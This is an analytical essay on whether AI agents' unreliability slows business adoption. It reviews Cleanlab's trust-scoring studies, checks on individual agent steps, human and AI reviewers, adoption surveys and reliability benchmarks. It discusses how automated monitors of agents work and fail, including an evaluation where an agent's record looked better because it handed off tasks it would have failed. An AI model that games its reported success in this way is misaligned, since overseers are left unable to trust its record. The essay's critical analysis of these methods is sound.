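An agent may take twenty steps before the customer sees anything. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, all twenty succeed about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, the figure falls to 36%. In practice the steps are not independent, because an agent can notice a failed search and repeat it, or accept a false result and build on it. *AgentHallu*, a benchmark of 693 recorded agent runs, covers the second case. The task is to identify the step that first sent a run wrong.

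A company therefore has to decide whether to score only the agent's final reply or every step. Scoring only the final reply takes fewer checks, but the agent may have already refunded the wrong order by then. Scoring every step catches mistakes earlier, but false alarms accumulate over the steps, just as errors do. If a check wrongly stops 2% of correct steps, it will interrupt about a third of twenty-step tasks in which the agent makes no mistakes.

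*SABER* (2025) suggests a way to reduce checking by separating steps that change something, such as issuing a refund or deleting a file, from steps that only gather information. Sharma, Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench*, argue for checking actions before the agent carries them out, since judging the output afterwards can't prevent harm. A sensible policy would combine the two ideas, applying a strict threshold just before a refund and a looser one for looking up an order. The strict check would also need to examine the information behind the refund, because a bad lookup can make a wrong refund look justified.

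Cleanlab has tested both final replies and individual steps. In *Benchmarking real-time trust scoring across five AI Agent architectures*, Lim and Mueller (2025) scored only the final replies of five agent designs. The questions were factual, and some required several sources. The system withheld any reply that scored below 0.8.

| Agent design | Worked examples in its instructions? | Fall in wrong replies |
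|---|---|---|
| Act: chooses actions without written reasoning | No | 56.2% |
| ReAct (zero-shot): reasons before each action | No | 55.8% |
| ReAct: reasons before each action | Yes | 15.7% |
| PlanAct: writes a full plan, then acts | Yes | 24.5% |
| PlanReAct: plans, then reasons before each action | Yes | 10.0% |

The score was much less useful for the designs that had worked examples to follow. With PlanReAct, 90% of the wrong replies still got through. The improvement came entirely from withholding replies, which the study counts as "not attempted", so it gave customers no new correct answers. Lim and Mueller show that a company can use graded questions to choose a threshold that keeps wrong replies below a limit such as 5%. They say this does not reduce helpfulness "too severely", but how large a reduction is acceptable depends on who has to answer the withheld questions.

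In *Automated Hallucination Correction for AI Agents*, Huang and Mueller (2025) scored every message and tool request from an agent on Tau²-Bench, a benchmark in which the agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The agent ran on GPT-5, and the scoring used the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Huang and Mueller report that failures fell by up to 50%.

How much that helps depends on how often the agent failed to begin with. In tests from Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of AI tests, GPT-5 succeeded on 58% of the airline tasks, 82.5% of the retail tasks and 93.9% of the telecoms tasks. Halving the failures would cut the airline agent's failure rate from 42% to 21%, which is still too high for most airlines, and the telecoms agent's from about 6% to 3%.

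Huang and Mueller tried two remedies. In one, the system passed the conversation to a person as soon as any step scored below the threshold. They then counted failures only among the conversations that the agent kept, so the agent's record improved whenever it gave up a task it would have failed. (They also write that lower thresholds reduced failures more. This is presumably a slip, since a lower threshold sends fewer conversations to people.)

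The evidence for the other remedy is better because every task stayed in the count. The system showed the model its doubtful step, explained the doubt, asked for a new step, and used the new one if it scored higher. One customer wanted to exchange an item for a wool overcoat or a peacoat, and the agent began looking up a fleece jacket. After the warning, it told the customer that the shop had no coats but did have fleece jackets. These retries raised the success rate in all three businesses without human help, and Cleanlab has released the code so others can repeat the test.

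An agent's own confidence is a poor substitute for such checks. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* finds that agents' ability to tell which tasks they will solve has worsened in some cases. This supports Northcutt's claim that models do not automatically get better at identifying their own failures as they become more capable.

### The limits of reviewers

The weakest assumption in the workflow may be that reviewers fix 90% of the errors they see. Neither the SVAMP figure nor Cleanlab's two agent studies measured this. Research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily, gives reasons to doubt it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that look for security flaws, summarises research finding that people follow wrong advice and overlook problems the machine did not flag. Explanations can make people more trusting, which is a concern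 for a product that explains its scores. Frequent false alarms lead people to ignore the machine instead. In the invented example, 120 of the 200 flagged answers were false alarms, as were 308 of the 400 flagged at the higher threshold.

Reviewers do better when checking an answer is much easier than working it out, and when they make their own decision before seeing the AI's. A company could put the relevant policy next to each flagged reply and ask the reviewer for a verdict before showing the score. Deciding first also has a risk, because people tend to look for support for what they already think. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes that tendency as a challenge for human oversight of AI.

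Northcutt does not expect people to do this work for ever. He predicts that eventually only AI will be able to evaluate other AI, according to *The end of human validation in AI (is closer than you think)*, an account of an interview with him in the newsletter The Homebase. This is hard to reconcile with his advice to build on human feedback, unless the feedback is a temporary stage.

AI reviewers also make mistakes. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted 145 errors in papers and had two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, review them. The models found only a small fraction of the errors, though a one-sentence instruction to verify the content roughly doubled that share. Both are much weaker than the best models of 2026. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined 4,551 judgements on compliance tasks and found that some AI overseers confidently rejected correct work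 when it came with an elaborate record of how it was done. In a support system, that would fill the human review queue with correct answers.

Selective review can still beat reading every answer, even if the reviewers aren't very good. If staff read all 1,000 answers and catch only 60% of the errors, because they get bored when 90% of the answers are correct, they leave 40 wrong answers. They leave 28 when they read 200 carefully. To do better than selective review, they would have to catch more than 72% of the errors while reading five times as much. Reusable corrections should also shorten the queue over time, leaving more attention for each new case.

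That reply holds only if staff check more carefully when they have fewer answers to review. A company can test this by adding answers it knows are wrong and counting how many staff catch. Staff should also read a random sample of the high-scoring answers, because otherwise the 20 errors among them will reach customers without anyone at the company seeing them.

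## Is unreliability what holds adoption back?

In 2025 Cleanlab surveyed engineering and AI leaders about agents. Only 95 of the 1,837 respondents, about 5%, had agents in production. Fewer than one in three of those teams were satisfied with their monitoring and guardrail tools, and nearly half were looking at alternatives. Cleanlab called reliability the weakest link in the software that agents run on.

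These figures fit Northcutt's argument but can't establish it, because the detailed results come only from the 95 people who already had agents in production. The employers of the other 1,742 might be holding back, but the survey doesn't include their reasons.

The 5% is also less reliable than it looks. Cleanlab doesn't explain how it found the 1,837 people, and it accepted only leaders whose agents handled thousands of real interactions, so the 5% is in effect the share who passed a strict screening. Garrepy reports that Cleanlab ran the research with a survey platform and "Menlo", presumably Menlo Ventures, which had invested in Cleanlab.

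Cleanlab also had a product to sell. It presented itself as the "reliability layer" for business AI, and in its survey report it advises engineering leaders to invest early in "reliability layers". Teams that disliked their guardrail tools were its most likely customers. Their dissatisfaction may well be real, but it doesn't show that their agents were unreliable, since a team can dislike such tools for being slow or expensive.

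Among firms in regulated industries such as finance and health care, 70% changed their agent software at least every three months, compared with 41% of other firms. If the 95 respondents split evenly between the two groups, each figure would have a margin of error of 13 or 14 percentage points, even with a random sample. The gap is wide enough that some of it is probably real. But Cleanlab writes in its summary that the regulated firms "rebuild" their systems this often, and in the fuller text that they "update" them, which could mean only switching to a newer model every quarter.

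Northcutt put most weight on the finding that only 5% of the teams named accurate tool calling, the step in which an agent uses other software, as a top technical challenge. He took this as proof that "most so-called AI agents can't reliably do what they claim", and told Garrepy that anyone not concerned about tool calling isn't building an agent.

Five per cent of 95 is about five people. The other 90 may have been unconcerned because their agents' tool calls worked, or because something else worried them more. In the Princeton study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made tools time out or return errors, and most of the models they tested handled these failures well. Cleanlab could have answered this by asking how often tool calls failed.

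### Changing technology and slow purchasing

Northcutt blames rapid changes in the technology as well as unreliability. "Stacks keep shifting, and progress resets every quarter," he says in the survey report. One respondent had moved from LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, to Microsoft's Azure in two months and was then thinking of moving back. Briefly's *Cleanlab CEO*, a summary of an interview he gave to Computerworld, also attributes the difficulty of agent projects to the speed of these changes.

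Northcutt is just as critical of how companies buy software. He told Garrepy that a big bank takes about six months to start a first pilot and another three months to consider building the product in-house. Several of Cleanlab's deals took two years, and the product had changed by then. He advises companies to approve suppliers in two to four weeks, which would also benefit Cleanlab as a start-up that sells software.

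Some of this leads back to reliability. When a company replaces the model inside an agent, its old test results no longer show how the agent will behave. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, lists instability after model updates and unreliable signals from testing among six main challenges. In November, Murphy (2026) reported in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* that technology leaders expected model changes to be a challenge in 2027.

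A bank may also take nine months because it is afraid of wrong answers. But large companies were slow to buy software long before language models existed, so slow purchasing would delay the adoption of agents even if they never made a mistake.

### Five other explanations

The best evidence on what agent builders struggle with is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in production or in a pilot. Of those 86, 38% ranked "core technical performance" as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance.

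Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main bottleneck, but 62% of respondents put something else first. The other 38% chose a category that also includes robustness and scalability, so some of them may have been worried about handling more users.

A 2025 report by Challapally and colleagues for MIT's Project NANDA found that 95% of organisations were struggling to get meaningful value from AI. According to Cleanlab's summary, the biggest barrier was how organisations were designed, not their budgets. AI tools that companies built themselves failed twice as often as those they developed with outside partners. Both groups could use much the same models, so the models' errors alone are unlikely to explain the difference. The partners may have been better at fitting the tools to the work. They may also have tested them more thoroughly, in which case reliability is part of the explanation.

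**Integration.** Even an agent that never makes a mistake can't issue a refund without access to the payment system. Deloitte points out that companies' older systems were not designed for agents, and that the usual connections to them create bottlenecks. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, five of the 20 teams had trouble fitting agents into older systems with existing security and compliance rules. They class this as a reliability problem, which is a broad use of the term. Northcutt's remedy wouldn't help here, because scoring an agent's answers doesn't connect the agent to the systems it needs.

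**Security.** Sixty-nine percent of the deployed agents retrieved confidential data, but the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed put correctness ahead of security, and mostly protected themselves by restricting what the agent could do. These interviews are evidence against security being the main obstacle for companies that have deployed agents. They offer little evidence about companies that haven't, which may include those most worried about their data.

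The research firm Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. HR Brew's *Beating the AI hype* (2025) gives the reasons as rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. Only the last is close to Northcutt's diagnosis. An agent's value can be unclear because nobody has measured it. Only 39% of the teams in Pan and colleagues' survey had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work.

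Gartner's forecast has also changed as others have repeated it. Deloitte writes that the projects will "fail", while according to an article from Loyola University Chicago, they will be cancelled or fail to reach production. A company that cancels an accurate agent because it costs too much does not have the reliability problem Northcutt describes.

Perhaps businesses held back because the models couldn't do the work. Holmes reported in *A Reality Check on Agents* (2025) that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought AI would take at least a decade to automate entire jobs. If a model gets most of a job wrong, an accurate trustworthiness score will send most of it back to people, which prevents harm but saves little labour. This explanation has weakened as models have improved, and it was always stronger for whole jobs than for single tasks such as sorting invoices.

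### Why surveys disagree about how many companies use agents

Estimates of how many organisations use agents differ enormously, mainly because the surveys count different things.

| Source | Who was counted | What they had | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanlab | 1,837 survey respondents | Agents in production, with thousands of real interactions | 5% |
| Deloitte | Organisations | Agents in active use in production | 11% |
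| Pan and colleagues | 306 practitioners who build agents | An agent in production or in a pilot | 28% |
| Deloitte | Organisations | Agents in a pilot | 38% |
| Loyola University Chicago | Organisations | Any form of agent adoption | 79% |

A firm trying out a support agent on a few hundred customers would count towards the 79% and the 38%, and an engineer who built the agent would count towards the 28%. But the firm would not count towards Deloitte's 11% or Cleanlab's 5%. The figures also depend on who answers. Pan and colleagues found many of their respondents through events for agent developers, where agents are more common than in business at large.

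The surveys also differ in what they count as an agent. Northcutt told Garrepy that real agents coordinate work across several systems and that most deployments don't yet do this. By that definition, even the 5% figure might be too high.

Cleanlab says its result shows that MIT's estimate "understated just how early the market really is". The two figures aren't comparable, because the MIT figure, as Cleanlab reports it, concerns getting value from AI, whereas Cleanlab counted agents in production, which can still lose money. Garrepy gives a third version, in which 95% of AI projects fail before they reach production.

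The Loyola article compares its 79% with a figure of 11% in production and calls the difference a "governance gap". Poor governance may explain some of that gap, but some of it is companies that started recently and haven't finished testing.

### How companies deploy unreliable agents anyway

Pan and colleagues found many agents in use, which is odd if reliability is the main bottleneck. They attribute this to teams giving agents very little freedom. Of the deployed agents, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five, which leaves fewer chances for errors to compound.

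In 16 of the 20 teams interviewed, agents follow a workflow that engineers laid out in advance. One agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another investigates faults in live software and writes bug reports, but can't change the software. About half of the agents' users are the company's own employees, who can spot a mistake before it reaches a customer.

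This somewhat supports Northcutt's view of tool calling, since an agent with a fixed list of steps has few chances to choose the wrong tool. But the teams chose these designs because they wanted control, so a simple agent may be a sign of good engineering rather than immaturity.

Most of these teams gave the agent part of a job and had a person check the result. This fits neither of the outcomes Northcutt presents, in which companies either keep AI away from expensive mistakes or deploy it and suffer the consequences. Unreliability limited how much work the teams handed over, but it didn't stop them from deploying.

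Two of the teams had developed something close to Northcutt's remedy themselves. A second model rates its confidence in each response, experts review the doubtful ones, and the team checks a random sample of the rest. This is encouraging for the method but less so for Cleanlab, which sells it. Most companies in Cleanlab's own survey also checked accuracy with tools they had built themselves.

The interviews also weaken the objection that scoring makes customers wait. Two thirds of the deployed agents were allowed to take minutes or longer to respond, which is plenty of time for a few extra requests to a model. The objection still applies to phone agents.

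Both surveys leave out companies that tried an agent, found too many mistakes and gave up, which are the companies that would best support Northcutt's case. Cleanlab questioned people with agents in production, and Pan and colleagues analysed agents that had at least reached a pilot.

Coding assistants are the clearest example of AI being adopted even though it is unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues attribute their wide use to programmers reviewing the code before it takes effect. They think an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

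This counts against the claim that businesses will hold back until AI is reliable, but it fits the reasoning behind the claim rather well. Programmers can compile code and run tests on it, so they can find many of the errors with little effort. An insurance agent's error may not be discovered until the insurer refuses to pay. If Northcutt is right about why errors matter, adoption should be fastest where errors are easiest to find, such as in coding.

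### Do better models become more reliable?

Northcutt's stronger claim is that more capable models will not remove the obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues tested this more directly than a survey could. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some tools fail.

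They scored consistency separately from accuracy. If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is:

(2p − 1)²

Five successes out of five score 1, as do five failures, because both outcomes are equally predictable. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The overall reliability score combines this score with measures of whether the model takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, how well it handles disturbances, and how well its stated confidence matches its results.

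Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

That is good evidence for Northcutt, but the formula makes progress look worse than it would seem to a customer. Suppose an agent used to fail a task all five times and now succeeds four times out of five. It has become far more useful, but its consistency has fallen from 1 to 0.36. As success rates approach 100%, consistency has to rise too, so the gap between capability and reliability can't last forever.

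Models' stated confidence also now matches their average success rate more closely, which one would not expect from Northcutt's argument. On the general tasks, however, they did not get noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for deciding which tasks to check.

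Newer evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, to test whether a model that answers one correctly also gets the others right.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Kelly and colleagues contrast lapses such as miscounting mugs with AI's recent successes in mathematics, including computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

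Much of the drop from 97% to 86% comes from requiring several right answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with unrelated errors, will get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). So the benchmark mostly shows how a small error rate adds up when a job has to go right every time. A company that looks only at the single-try score will underestimate how often such a job fails.

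The comparison between models is awkward for Northcutt's argument. Almost all of them could answer nearly every family of questions at least some of the time, but the share they answered consistently was lower by between 7.6 and 80.1 percentage points. One of the five best models had the smallest gap. On these questions, at least, using a better model improves reliability a good deal.

The benchmark also differs from business work. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the error rates aren't typical of everyday use. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters more to a firm that reads photographs of damaged cars than to one that answers emails. Every question needed a single reply, without tools or a chain of actions.

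### The forecasts for 2026 and 2027

Late in 2025 Northcutt told Garrepy that "the trough of disillusionment is coming in 2026", using Gartner's name for the stage when excitement about a new technology gives way to disappointment. He thought this would be healthy. He expected dependable business agents in 2027 rather than 2026, and Briefly's headline on the Computerworld interview also gives 2027.

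This was close to the consensus. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* expected companies to put off a quarter of their AI spending until 2027. According to MIT Sloan, the management researchers Thomas Davenport and Randy Bean also thought agents weren't yet ready for widespread business use.

The models had no trough in 2026, as the mathematics shows, but it is harder to judge whether businesses went through one. The technology leaders in Murphy's November article named agents' permissions, changing models and the measurement of business value as challenges for 2027. Those are mostly the worries of organisations that intend to keep using agents. But disillusionment usually starts when organisations can't say what a technology is worth, and the leaders' concerns suggest that many still couldn't say what agents were worth.

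*Fully autonomous AI hits reality* (Sandle, 2026), also published in November, describes agents moving from answering questions to acting on companies' systems. Sandle expects 2027 to bring "graduated autonomy", with tighter controls, selective automation and people supervising the work. Pan and colleagues found much the same arrangement in 2025, with less capable agents.

Northcutt's 2027 forecast depends on what "dependable" means. If it means an agent that does a narrow job while a person checks the results, some companies had one before he made the prediction. If it means an agent that works across several systems, which he calls a real agent, and that companies can leave unattended, then Sandle's forecast for 2027 is more cautious than Northcutt's.
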